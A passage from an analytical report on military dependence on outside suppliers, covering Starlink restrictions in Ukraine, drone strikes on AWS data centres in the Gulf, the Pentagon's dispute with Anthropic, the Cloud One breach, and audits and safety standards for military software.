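Other things changed besides the block. InformNapalm, a Ukrainian volunteer group, says that it tricked Russian soldiers into revealing the details of 2,425 terminals, and that Ukrainian artillery and drones then struck some of the locations. The BBC couldn't verify this. If the claim is true, some Russian units went silent because they had been hit. Ukraine may also have timed its offensive to exploit the block, in which case it captured ground because of the troops and shells it committed as well as the lost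 link.

Comparing sectors would help to separate these causes. Suppose that daily Russian assaults fell from 40 to 20 where units relied heavily on Starlink, and from 40 to 30 where they hardly used it. The second fall must have had other causes, such as weather, so the estimated effect of the block would be

(40 − 20) − (40 − 30) = 10 assaults a day,

or half the fall in the first group. (The numbers are invented.) Analysts would need to know which Russian units had used Starlink and would have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Ukraine's commanders may hold enough data for this, but they haven't published the comparison.

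People sometimes treat forecasts from that month as results. UNN's *Starlink blockade for Russians will slow down strikes on Ukraine's logistics* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, judged that the block would probably hinder Russian strikes on supply routes. The prediction was reasonable, but it was not a count of strikes. Meanwhile, Russia's offensive and its mass drone and missile attacks continued. Many long-range weapons follow a programmed route and do not need Starlink.

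The list also affected Ukrainian users, since every terminal needed approval. Soldiers registered theirs through DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield platform. A unit whose only internet connection was an unregistered terminal would have needed another connection to restore it.

### Speed limits on Ukrainian drones

On the morning of 14 October 2026, Ukraine's military command reported that its drones were losing their Starlink satellite connection above 160 km/h, and several operations failed, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) states that SpaceX imposed the limits without warning at the request of the White House. Meduza likewise reports that sources in the Western media blame the Trump administration, which was in a dispute with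 Ukraine's president, but says it is unclear how the White House was making its decisions. An adviser to the president and a volunteer who had advised the defence minister were the first to report the restrictions publicly, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026).

A speed limit harms some functions much more than others. A terminal on a headquarters roof doesn't move, so it keeps working, but a strike drone has to slow down or lose contact with its operator. Flying 100 kilometres takes about 38 minutes at 160 km/h and 86 minutes at 70 km/h, if the drone can stay in the air at that speed. The slower flight exposes the drone to air defences for longer, so the operator could protect the mission by flying fast without a link.

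An inventory that recorded only whether Starlink was available would not have shown this failure, or that the dependence arose because Starlink made new missions possible. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina 2026) reports that from spring 2026 the service allowed Ukrainian drones to hit moving targets dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. Replacing it would be slow. A Ukrainian legislator quoted by heise online said that covering the country would take several hundred satellites, while the planned national space force would start with eight to ten, only one or two of them for communications.

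### Workarounds and what they depend on

Soldiers and engineers on both sides have found ways to do without a radio link or satellite navigation:

| Workaround | What it replaces | What it needs instead | Effect on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable to the drone | The radio link | An unbroken cable and enough lift to carry the spool | The operator keeps video and command until impact, unless the cable breaks |
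| Relay on a mast or another drone | A direct radio link or a satellite | Power, a good position and spare capacity | One failure can cut off every drone that uses the relay |
| Matching the ground to a stored map | Satellite navigation | Current maps or imagery and a usable view | The drone can respect a boundary without satellites, but a wrong match may go unnoticed |
| Onboard target tracking | The link during the final approach | A processor, a trained model and a clear picture | The operator chooses the target but may be unable to cancel |

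Cable is the best of these for control, because it keeps the operator in contact through the last seconds of the approach, when radio links tend to fail. It also carries no radio signal that can be jammed. But it can snag or snap, and a drone with no radio then cannot receive commands. Both armies buy much of their fibre from China, so this workaround also makes them rely on a foreign supplier.

Weight is the other cost. In theory, the power that a drone with rotors needs to hover rises with its weight to the power of 1.5. Adding a 1-kilogram spool to a 3-kilogram drone multiplies the power by

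(4 ÷ 3)^1.5 = 1.54,

which shortens the flight by about 35% with the same battery. An onboard computer costs much less. If the drone hovers on 500 watts, a computer that weighs 100 grams and uses 10 watts shortens the flight by about 7%, mostly because of its weight.

Map matching becomes less reliable as the ground changes. The Storm Shadow missile carries two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the terrain below with an internal map. Hills keep their shape for years, so the map stays accurate for a long time. Matching a small drone's camera images to stored photographs is harder, because snow or a week of shelling can make a village unrecognisable. Someone has to supply new photographs and load them before each flight, and a foreign government that supplies them can withhold them.

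Onboard tracking still needs a person or another navigation method to bring the drone close enough for its camera to pick up the target. It also has the weaknesses of image detectors, which detect almost nothing in the dark. A drone with both a cable and onboard tracking can fall back on tracking if the cable snaps, though both depend on the same camera.

These workarounds soon lose their effectiveness. Patt told Congress that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before someone has to reprogram or replace it, and that a new weapon performs at its peak for only about two weeks. Even a drone with excellent onboard guidance therefore needs programmers who can keep changing it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) credits new Russian drone technology and tactics with helping Russia to advance.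 Because units adopted these changes together, analysts can't tell from the advance how much each one contributed.

### Hit rates with onboard guidance

The most widely quoted figures come from CSIS's report on Ukraine's autonomous warfare, which states that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80% and cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These may be a single finding, since each claim roughly follows from the other. A success rate of 10–20% means an average of five to ten drones per hit, and a rate of 70–80% means 1.3 or 1.4. CSIS doesn't publish the flight counts readers would need to check the figures.

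Sources differ considerably on how often drones hit their targets without AI guidance. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for defence technology, told Reuters in July 2024 that most units hit with 30–50% of their piloted attack drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%. He predicted a rate of about 80% for AI-guided drones. That would roughly double the rate for most units, whereas CSIS's figures imply a roughly four- to sevenfold increase. Makarchuk's 80% was a forecast, and he had a stake in the technology.

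Patt puts efficiency at about 50% for units that can reprogram their own drones and about 20% for those that wait for a company to do it, but he doesn't define efficiency. Units with their own programmers probably also have better pilots and commanders, so software probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The same problem affects any comparison in which the best units receive onboard guidance first.

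A hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 50 get close enough to lock on to a target. If pilots then steer by radio, jamming defeats most of the 50 and 15 hit. With onboard guidance, 40 hit. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise an 80% hit rate by counting only the drones that locked on, but a commander deciding how many to order would get 40 hits from every 100 launched.

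Even 40 hits may overstate the benefit, because a drone may hit a decoy, a wreck or the wrong vehicle. If the crew's video cuts out before impact, as it often does under jamming, the crew may not know what the drone hit. A second drone can film the result, but only if its own link is working.

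## Loss of cloud computing, AI suppliers and intelligence data in wartime

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon told customers that it could not recover some of the data stored there. A satellite link usually works again when jamming stops, but a burnt or flooded server may not, and any records not copied elsewhere are lost with it. Armed forces rent computing from Amazon and a few other large companies, so they face the same risk.

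### How the Gulf data centres failed

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each cloud region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres. The UAE region has three zones. A customer that keeps copies of its systems in several zones can keep operating if one fails.

*Increased Error Rates* (2026), a copy of Amazon's notices kept by the outage tracker IsDown, records the sequence of events in the UAE. The times below are when Amazon published each notice, except in the first row.

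| UAE time | What Amazon reported |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 16:00 to 16:30 | Objects hit a data centre in one zone and start a fire; the fire service shuts off the power and the generators |
| 1 March, 20:59 | Extra demand in the other two zones delays the creation of new servers |
| 2 March, 00:14 | Customers have trouble obtaining network addresses and assigning them to servers |
| 2 March, 06:01 | Customers can move their addresses to the working zones |
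| 2 March, 10:46 | A second zone has lost power; nobody can start new servers anywhere in the region |
| 2 March, 14:53 | Storage requests fail at a high rate, and so does the website for managing servers |
| 3 March, 04:19 | Amazon confirms that drone strikes caused the damage |

The generators were no help because firefighters had to turn them off. In some places, the water used to fight the fires did further damage. A planned power cut at a military base would not reveal the risk of such a shutdown, because these exercises test only whether the generators can run.

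Amazon had designed its main storage service, S3, to survive the complete loss of one zone, and it worked normally until the second zone failed about 17 hours after the first. Many other services, including databases and monitoring tools, depend on S3 and a database service called DynamoDB, so they failed in turn. Some customers in the third zone had trouble even though its own equipment was working. The strikes were a common cause of failure in two zones, and the disruption then cascaded to the third.

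Servers already running in the third zone kept going, but customers couldn't start new ones. This can happen because a cloud has two parts. One does the customers' work, such as storing files or running a model. The other, the *control plane*, creates servers, assigns addresses and permissions, and installs updates. A headquarters whose software was already running in the third zone might have noticed little, but one that planned to start its backup there after losing the first zone would have had no backup.

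The surviving zones also had to absorb the displaced work. By the same rule as for the four radio relays, three equally loaded zones can survive the loss of one only if each runs at no more than 67% of capacity, and the loss of two only if each runs at no more than 33%. Amazon hasn't published how full its zones were.

In its early notices, Amazon described a localised power issue and advised customers to move to another zone or region. Customers who chose the wrong zone lost service again the next morning. Amazon took about 36 hours to confirm the drone strikes. Customers needed to know the cause when choosing where to move, because a nearby data centre is a sensible backup after an ordinary electrical fault but may be an enemy's next target.

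Backup plans usually assume that zones fail independently. If each of three zones were out of action for one random day a year, the chance of two being out on a given day would be about

3 × (1/365)² = 1 in 44,000,

or once in 120 years. In the UAE it took less than a day, because one enemy was attacking both. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, likewise attributes the failure of standard backup plans to simultaneous damage at several sites.

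### A month to leave Bahrain

The failure in Bahrain was slower. A drone strike near one facility disabled one zone on 2 March, but the others kept working, according to the notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Amazon reported a second disruption on 23 March. It was unclear whether a drone had hit the facility or landed nearby, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026).

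MongoDB rents servers from Amazon to run databases for its customers. Its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) reports that by 1 April the databases it ran in Bahrain had stopped, and that nobody could move them to another region or use backups there. A military unit that bought its database from MongoDB might not have listed Amazon as a supplier.

Customers therefore had about a month to leave. *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, states that most did and dates the loss of the second zone to April. On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to fail, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). The third UAE zone was operating normally in March but is listed as affected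 in the September notice, which is copied in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*.

Moving data requires a readable copy and working tools, so a customer who waits to assess the damage may lose the chance to move it. Some governments also require certain data to stay in the country, which limits the use of a backup abroad, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. A unit could address both problems in peacetime by getting legal permission for a foreign copy and deciding that the loss of one zone will trigger the move.

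Status labels were sometimes misleading. Pingoru marked the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, while the region was completely offline. MongoDB did the same on 3 September to tidy its status page, although its notice said the problem was continuing. Software that checked only the label would have reported the region as healthy, though staff who read MongoDB's notice would have known it was not.

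### Civilian harm and unproven military effects

The damage disrupted civilian services. The ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat and several financial companies had outages or poor service, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet. EnterpriseAM's own website came back after staff moved it to another cloud region and restored missing data by hand from local systems. The damage also impaired services government bodies relied on, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Reuters, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported trouble with some banking operations.

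The evidence of military effects is much weaker. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the data centres supported enemy intelligence activities. Experts cited by Bloomberg linked the choice of target to Amazon's $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*. These accounts concern Iran's motive and don't identify any military program that stopped. Amazon's notices don't name the affected customers.

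Claims from the Iranian side also need checking one by one. Media linked to the Guards said that Iran had also targeted Microsoft facilities, but Futurism's *Iran Is Bombing Data Centers in Retaliation* reported that week that Microsoft had no outages in the region. The continued US air campaign suggests that any military loss was small or brief, but doesn't rule one out, because a military customer could have switched to another region without announcing it. A log showing that a particular application failed when its zone lost power would be much better evidence.

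Attacks on data centres have since become more common. UNN also relays that the United States and Israel struck data centres in Tehran linked to the Guards. *Облачные провайдеры стали военной целью* (Antipov, 2026) reports that satellites recorded new damage to data centres in Bahrain in August. By October, data centres in Russia and Ukraine had also been attacked, according to *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026). The UAE is considering underground, blast-resistant or dispersed buildings for a major AI project. Dispersal would help against drones, as long as the buildings don't all depend on the same control plane.

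### The breach of Cloud One

An attacker who gets into a control plane can reach many applications without damaging a building. In November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). Three anonymous people familiar with the matter described the breach, and two other anonymous sources described its effects. The Air Force declined to discuss the security of specific systems.

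Cloud One runs scores of applications on computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. In *Cloud One*, a 2023 FedScoop commentary, the platform's leaders put the total at 100, including one for military dogs' medical records. Two of the systems that Reuters names matter more directly in combat. Cloud-Based Command and Control combines air defence radar and other data from across North America. The Theater Integrated Combat Munitions System tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations.

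According to one source, the intruders used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, which sets the permissions for many applications. Someone who breaks into a single application, such as the dog records, can normally see only that application's data. The source said that from the control plane, intruders could in theory check which aircraft were fit to fly or where spare parts were going. It was unclear whether they had done so.

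Having four suppliers may protect Cloud One if one company's data centre burns down, but it offers much less protection if the breached control plane manages all four. Reuters' sources didn't specify how far the control plane's authority extended.

The sources described three effects:

- The Air Force paused efforts to move more back-office applications onto the platform.
- Staff could not update applications already running there.
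- Some users lost their administrator rights.

These look like precautions by the defenders, though the report doesn't establish who ordered each one. Blocking updates can keep an intruder from installing harmful code, but it also stops staff from fixing other faults. Software companies had just disclosed a batch of serious vulnerabilities, so blocking updates may have left the platform open to another breach.

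No source reported that air defence or munitions tracking had stopped, or that either had given wrong information. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took anything. TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack* dates the discovery to October, but it relies on Reuters, whose sources said only that the discovery happened within the past month or so.

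Altered records would worry a commander more than stolen ones. If someone changed the number of missiles listed at a base, planners could assign aircraft to a mission for which no weapons existed. The Air Force could check the records by counting the missiles in a sample of depots, since an intruder in the cloud can't change the missiles themselves.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

A customer can also lose computing even when the buildings and cables are undamaged and the passwords still work. SpaceX's speed limits on Ukrainian drones had this effect, as did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose AI model Claude ran inside Maven.

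The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The company argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that the law and their own policies already covered both uses, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations.

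On 27 February 2026, the day before the strikes on Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. An internal memorandum of 6 March, reported by CBS News, set a 180-day limit, ending on 2 September. It gave priority to systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare, and allowed exemptions only for critical missions with no alternative.

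OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks within hours of Trump's order, but replacing the model in existing systems would take longer. Reuters reported that Palantir had built some of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude, so engineers would have to rebuild them. They would also have to repeat the tests, because another model may produce different output from the same prompt.

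The Pentagon said it feared Anthropic might interfere with its model, Claude, during a war. Anthropic told a court that it couldn't switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the military's classified systems. If that is right, an abrupt refusal by the company would have deprived the military of updates and technical support first, and of the model only later. The Pentagon ended the arrangement itself, so the episode doesn't show what happens when an AI company suddenly cuts off a military in combat.

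Anthropic filed two legal challenges on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. Both were provisional, so planners could not count on either lasting.

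### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft withdrew services from a military customer that wanted to keep them. In August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Their sources said officers had used the calls to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

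On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had reviewed its own business records, without reading the unit's data, and found support for parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands.

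The Israeli military had said in August that Microsoft wasn't working with it on storing or processing data. After the cut-off, an Israeli official told reporters that it had not damaged the military's operational abilities. This may be true, since The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, but an official has good reason not to admit a loss. Microsoft kept providing other services, including cybersecurity, so the case shows the effect of a partial withdrawal after seven weeks' notice.

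The length of the notice probably matters more than who ends the contract. Unit 8200 needed days to move its recordings, while the Pentagon expected to need months to remove a model from software built around it. An inventory would be more useful if it listed the time needed to switch from each service, preferably measured in a rehearsal, rather than listing both as "cloud services".

### The 2025 pause in intelligence for Ukraine

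A targeting system can lose the information it depends on even while its computers and models still work. On 5 March 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. He said President Trump doubted whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was committed to peace. The two leaders had quarrelled at the White House five days earlier. Sharing resumed on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted a US proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

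The US government suspended Ukrainian accounts on a system that supplies commercial satellite images. Maxar, which took many of the images, confirmed the suspension. Customers with their own contracts kept their access. France said it would continue to provide Ukraine with French intelligence, which could replace some of what Ukraine had lost.

Accounts of the military effects are less certain. TIME, citing Western and Ukrainian officials, reported that Ukraine had more difficulty detecting Russian bombers as they took off and so had less warning of attacks. It reported that the harm was greatest in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops had held ground since August 2024. Officials disagreed about how much defensive information Ukraine still received.

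Russian forces recaptured Sudzha, in Kursk, during the same week or just after. They had already been attacking Ukraine's supply roads there for weeks, with North Korean help, and Russian soldiers had crawled through a gas pipeline to get behind Ukrainian positions. The pause may have hastened the retreat, but the timing alone doesn't show by how much.

A week's interruption can be hard to notice on a screen, because old reports remain on the map. Imagine that a fifth of enemy guns move each day. After seven days without new information, the share still where the map shows them is

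0.8⁷ = 21%.

(The daily rate is invented.) A model that ranks those guns as targets will still produce a complete list. Unless the screen shows the age of each report, officers could fire at empty positions most of the time, or at whatever has since moved into them. The problem would also continue after the pause, because analysts have to replace the old reports once new ones start to arrive.

### The school in Minab

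On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said the strike killed more than 160 people, most of them children. Trump at first blamed Iran.

On 11 March The New York Times reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. According to people briefed on the inquiry, officers at US Central Command had produced the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it. Satellite images showed a fence between the two by 2016, so the record may have been wrong for about ten years.

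The weapon apparently went where its planners had sent it. The error was in the record of what the building was, so navigation, communications and computing could all have worked perfectly. The preliminary findings didn't explain why nobody had corrected the record or compared it with newer images before the strike.

The stale data is a preliminary official finding, but a causal role for AI is still only an allegation. Some commentators blamed the software for choosing the school because US forces were using Maven, which included Claude. Members of Congress asked Hegseth whether AI had helped to select it. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause and that human error was more probable, but they spoke before the inquiry was complete.

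Software could still have affected the risk without making the mistake. Faster planning leads to more strikes in a day, and each one tests another record. If 99.9% of target records are correct and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong record among 1,000 strikes is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

With 100 strikes, the chance is 10%, based on an assumed accuracy figure. The number of mistakes per strike is the same, but if the same staff check ten times as many targets, they have less time to find each mistake.

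Software that compared old and new satellite pictures might also have reduced the risk by flagging the fence for a person to examine. To find out whether AI contributed, investigators would need logs of what the software recommended, which records it used and what the officers saw. They could then give the same old record to planners working without the software. If those planners also chose the school, the record would be the main cause, regardless of which software had passed it on.

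### Computing close to the front

Some analysts want to move military computing from distant data centres to sites nearer the fighting. Kaluderovic (2026) argues for this in *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. By mid-2022 Ukraine had moved more than ten petabytes of government, university and business data to Western clouds, which protected the data from missiles. Kaluderovic argues that the move also made Ukraine dependent on network links that Russia attacks, and that those links are too slow and unreliable for commanding many drones.

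Kaluderovic opens with a hypothetical scenario, which she says had not happened when she wrote. A Ukrainian commander launches 800 air and ground drones that coordinate through a Western cloud, and after 18 minutes Russian jamming cuts the connection. The drones continue to follow old instructions while their targets move away. A footnote in the scenario cites a 2023 report by Watling and Reynolds, which describes Russian jamming in general, not an attack on a swarm run from the cloud.

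Her argument about bandwidth is stronger. One high-definition drone video uses about 10 megabits a second, and a Starlink terminal can send 10 to 30, enough for one to three such videos. If only 40 of the 800 drones sent video, they would need 14 to 40 terminals. A computer near the front could analyse the video and send only the results. Sending a 200-byte message every second would use 1,600 bits a second, about 6,000 times less than the video.

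The Starlink delay she cites, 25 to 60 milliseconds, is a weaker argument. Remote drivers began to perform worse at a delay of about 300 milliseconds, so the Starlink delay should not affect an officer approving targets, although it could matter for software that keeps drones from colliding.

Kaluderovic also compares Ukraine's roughly 58 data centres with Russia's 251, but the number of buildings is a poor measure of computing power or of how much of it serves the armed forces. Her point about electricity is more serious, because Russian attacks have destroyed about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half the pre-war level. Computers at the front also need power, often from generators whose fuel must come by road.

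In her scenario, a computer moved to a nearby trench would still need a link to the drones, and a jammer might block that link too. Computing on each drone avoids this problem, but the smaller models that fit there generally perform worse. A nearby computer is also no safer from attack than the much larger buildings damaged in the Gulf. The best arrangement is probably to copy permanent records to several distant regions and do urgent work near the unit.

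Local computing can also weaken human control. If the computer at the front sends a label and coordinates instead of video, the officer at headquarters cannot check the label. One remedy is to send a still picture of each proposed target. A 50-kilobyte picture takes 0.04 seconds to send over a 10-megabit-per-second link, and it might be enough to show that a truck proposed as a target is an ambulance.

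## Official audits and assessment rules

In October 2008 the Pentagon listed the 34 assets whose loss would do the most damage to its missions, and GAO asked their owners about electricity. All 34 needed it continuously, and 31 got it mainly from commercial grids, according to GAO's *Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2009). An audit that covers many sites can show that a dependency is widespread, but only if the auditors ask about it.

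### Commercial power since 2009

Owners reported that at least 24 of the 34 assets lost power between 2006 and 2008, for up to seven days. The outages harmed the missions of three. Backup power probably explains much of why so few missions were harmed, since GAO found diesel generators at all six sites it visited, though some outages may also have been short.

GAO surveyed every asset on the list, so the figure of 31 out of 34 has no sampling error. It can't be applied to an ordinary brigade, though, because the Joint Staff chose these assets for their exceptional importance.

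The assets also relied on services such as water, natural gas and air conditioning, which themselves need electricity. The Army Corps of Engineers was supposed to map these connections, but it couldn't do so inside the bases because the armed services hadn't sent it the data. By July 2009, only the Navy had begun to collect that data.

The Pentagon didn't own five of the 34 assets and had not assessed any of those five. Officials feared that telling a company or a foreign government that its asset was on the list could compromise security. Tracing a shared supplier today poses a similar problem, because detailed questions reveal how much a mission depends on that supplier.

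GAO read ten of the Pentagon's assessments, and none explicitly covered an outage lasting several weeks. Congress has since set targets for power availability on bases and required exercises in which the power is deliberately cut. The law limits each exercise to five days, which is shorter than the longest outage in GAO's survey.

In a later audit, 18 of 20 installations reported utility disruptions of eight hours or more, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015). That audit counted water as well as power, and whole installations instead of single assets, so the two results don't form a trend. GAO doesn't appear to have repeated the 2009 survey, so its best-known figure is now 17 years old.

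### GPS alternatives and joint data

GAO reported in 2021 that the Pentagon plans to keep GPS at the core of its navigation and timing and to use other technologies when GPS is degraded or unavailable. GAO's *GPS Alternatives* (2022) found that four of five alternative systems in development lacked a complete business case, the document that sets out a project's benefits, costs and risks. The council that oversees this work had set no goals for measuring its progress. These management failures mean that a planner couldn't safely assume an alternative would be ready by a given date, though they don't show that the alternatives would fail under jamming.

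The audits of shared data examine Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons across the services and with allies. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for it in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control*. GAO interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands, which run US operations, and found several problems that crossed organisational boundaries and that "no one is currently addressing". The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the other.

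The Pentagon had no common standard for labelling data that it shares with partners, so the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) recommends writing one. Without consistent labels, an ally's software may be unable to identify a record or determine who may see it, so a record the ally needs can fail to appear even when the radio link works.

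### What the Pentagon's testers found

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, checks whether new systems work in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists poor network availability and connectivity among the common problems, along with immature software and weakness against cyberattack. It doesn't say how many systems had each problem. Its overall results were:

| DOT&E's verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
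|---|---|---|
| Effective: can carry out its missions | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable: reliable, available, safe and usable by trained crews | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable: can withstand attack, including cyberattack | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The declines in the first two rows may be due to chance. With only 11 systems, the 95% confidence interval for the share that is effective runs from about 11% to 69%. The table also covers every kind of equipment, so it doesn't measure AI-enabled systems specifically.

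Staff use the Air Operations Center system to plan and direct air campaigns. The Air Force was installing a new version, Block 20, at numerous sites, but in fiscal 2025 it ran no operational test of Block 20 or of the supply chain that develops and distributes its software. Testers visited a centre that had both the old and new versions but couldn't collect usable data on the new one, partly because the programme office gave them too little support. DOT&E had been recommending checking the supply chain since its fiscal 2022 report. A flaw introduced there could reach every centre that installed the update, including any that planners were counting on as a backup.

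Some equipment has been tested, but in easy conditions. The LRASM anti-ship missile uses GPS to reach a starting point, then searches for the ship with its own sensors. All its launches in operational testing had taken place under benign environmental and threat conditions. To cover harder conditions, the Navy was relying on simulations that it was still validating.

Methods for attacking AI in a test are less developed. DOT&E held three working groups in fiscal 2025 on the methods and tools these tests need. So there are probably few public findings about AI yet, regardless of what faults the systems have.

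### Why some dependencies keep appearing

Electricity, satellite navigation, data sharing and network connections all recur in these documents. The evidence of a common problem in practice is strongest for electricity, because GAO counted both the assets that needed it and the outages they suffered. The reports on GPS alternatives and shared data describe unfinished work but don't count failures.

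Auditors also look where others direct them. GAO wrote these reports for congressional committees, mainly the armed services committees. DOT&E tests against cyberattack more often than against jamming and other threats in the radio spectrum. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all systems are vulnerable to cyberattack and half to jamming. If testers check 20 systems for the first and four for the second, they will find ten cyber weaknesses and only two jamming weaknesses. DOT&E says its test ranges need more transmitters to imitate enemy jamming of GPS and data links, so the bias toward cyber findings will probably continue.

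The audits barely mention dependence on cloud companies, though DOT&E has named testing in commercial clouds as a challenge. The losses of computing in the Gulf and at the Pentagon this year suggest that the problem is nonetheless common.

Future DOT&E reports may find fewer problems because the office has fewer staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by more than half in May 2025, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste. POGO reports that the office's oversight list then shrank by 99 programmes, though DOT&E says it merged some entries, so not all 99 lost oversight. GAO concluded in June 2026 that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The cuts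 matter most for equipment that the Pentagon buys by its faster route. DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of those programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

### US mission assurance policy

Mission assurance is the Pentagon's term for protecting whatever its essential missions need to continue, including networks, infrastructure and supply chains. The main documents are Directive 3020.40, from 2016, and Instruction 3020.45. GAO's 2009 survey cited an older edition of the instruction that covered only critical infrastructure. The Pentagon replaced that edition with a broader version in 2018, which it amended in 2022.

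The method starts with the mission, which officials divide into tasks. They list the assets each task needs and judge how badly the mission would suffer without each one. Assessors then examine those assets' weaknesses and the threats to them, and the responsible officials decide whether to reduce the risk or accept it. For a drone unit, this would lead from finding targets to transmitting video, then to the radio mast and its power supply. An assessor who follows the steps properly should notice if the backup radio is mounted on the same mast.

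The weakness is that this requires detailed knowledge of other people's equipment, which the Corps of Engineers couldn't get even from the armed services. A cloud company's internal connections are even harder to see.

### MIL-STD-882 and the degree of software control

MIL-STD-882 is the Pentagon's standard for finding and reducing hazards in equipment. Its E edition dates from 2012 and was amended in 2023. Analysts rate each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from improbable to frequent. A catastrophic accident is one that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million.

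Shared causes can change the rating. Suppose an air defence battery has two ways of recognising friendly aircraft, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing, and people die only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance is

(1/2,000)² = 1 in 4 million.

The standard's sample scale calls anything below 1 in a million improbable, and an improbable catastrophe is a medium risk. Suppose that losing one data link would disable both methods, and that the link has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The hazard is then remote instead of improbable, and the risk is serious, so a more senior official has to accept it. The standard's system hazard analysis includes common causes, but a contractor has to do that analysis only if the contract calls for it.

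Software gets different treatment, because nobody can read the failure rate of a new program from past records. The analyst instead asks how much control the software has. That answer and the severity together give an index from 1 to 5, and the lower the number, the more checking the software needs:

| Degree of software control | Index if someone could die | Index if the worst outcome is critical, such as a permanent partial disability |
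|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can detect the fault and step in | 1 | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 |
| Redundant: someone else must complete the command, and independent backups exist | 2 | 3 |
| Influential: informs the operator, who needn't act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 |
| No effect on safety | 5 | 5 |

A drone whose operator can cancel an attack might fall in the second row. If the link to the operator breaks, the drone moves to the first row, because nobody can step in. But when people could die, both rows give an index of 1, so losing human control doesn't change the required checking.

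Targeting software can fairly be classed as influential if the officer who makes the decision has other sources of information. If the software is the only source, a false coordinate can kill people as surely as a false command, and the influential category understates the danger. The classification therefore has to assume that the headquarters has lost its other sources.

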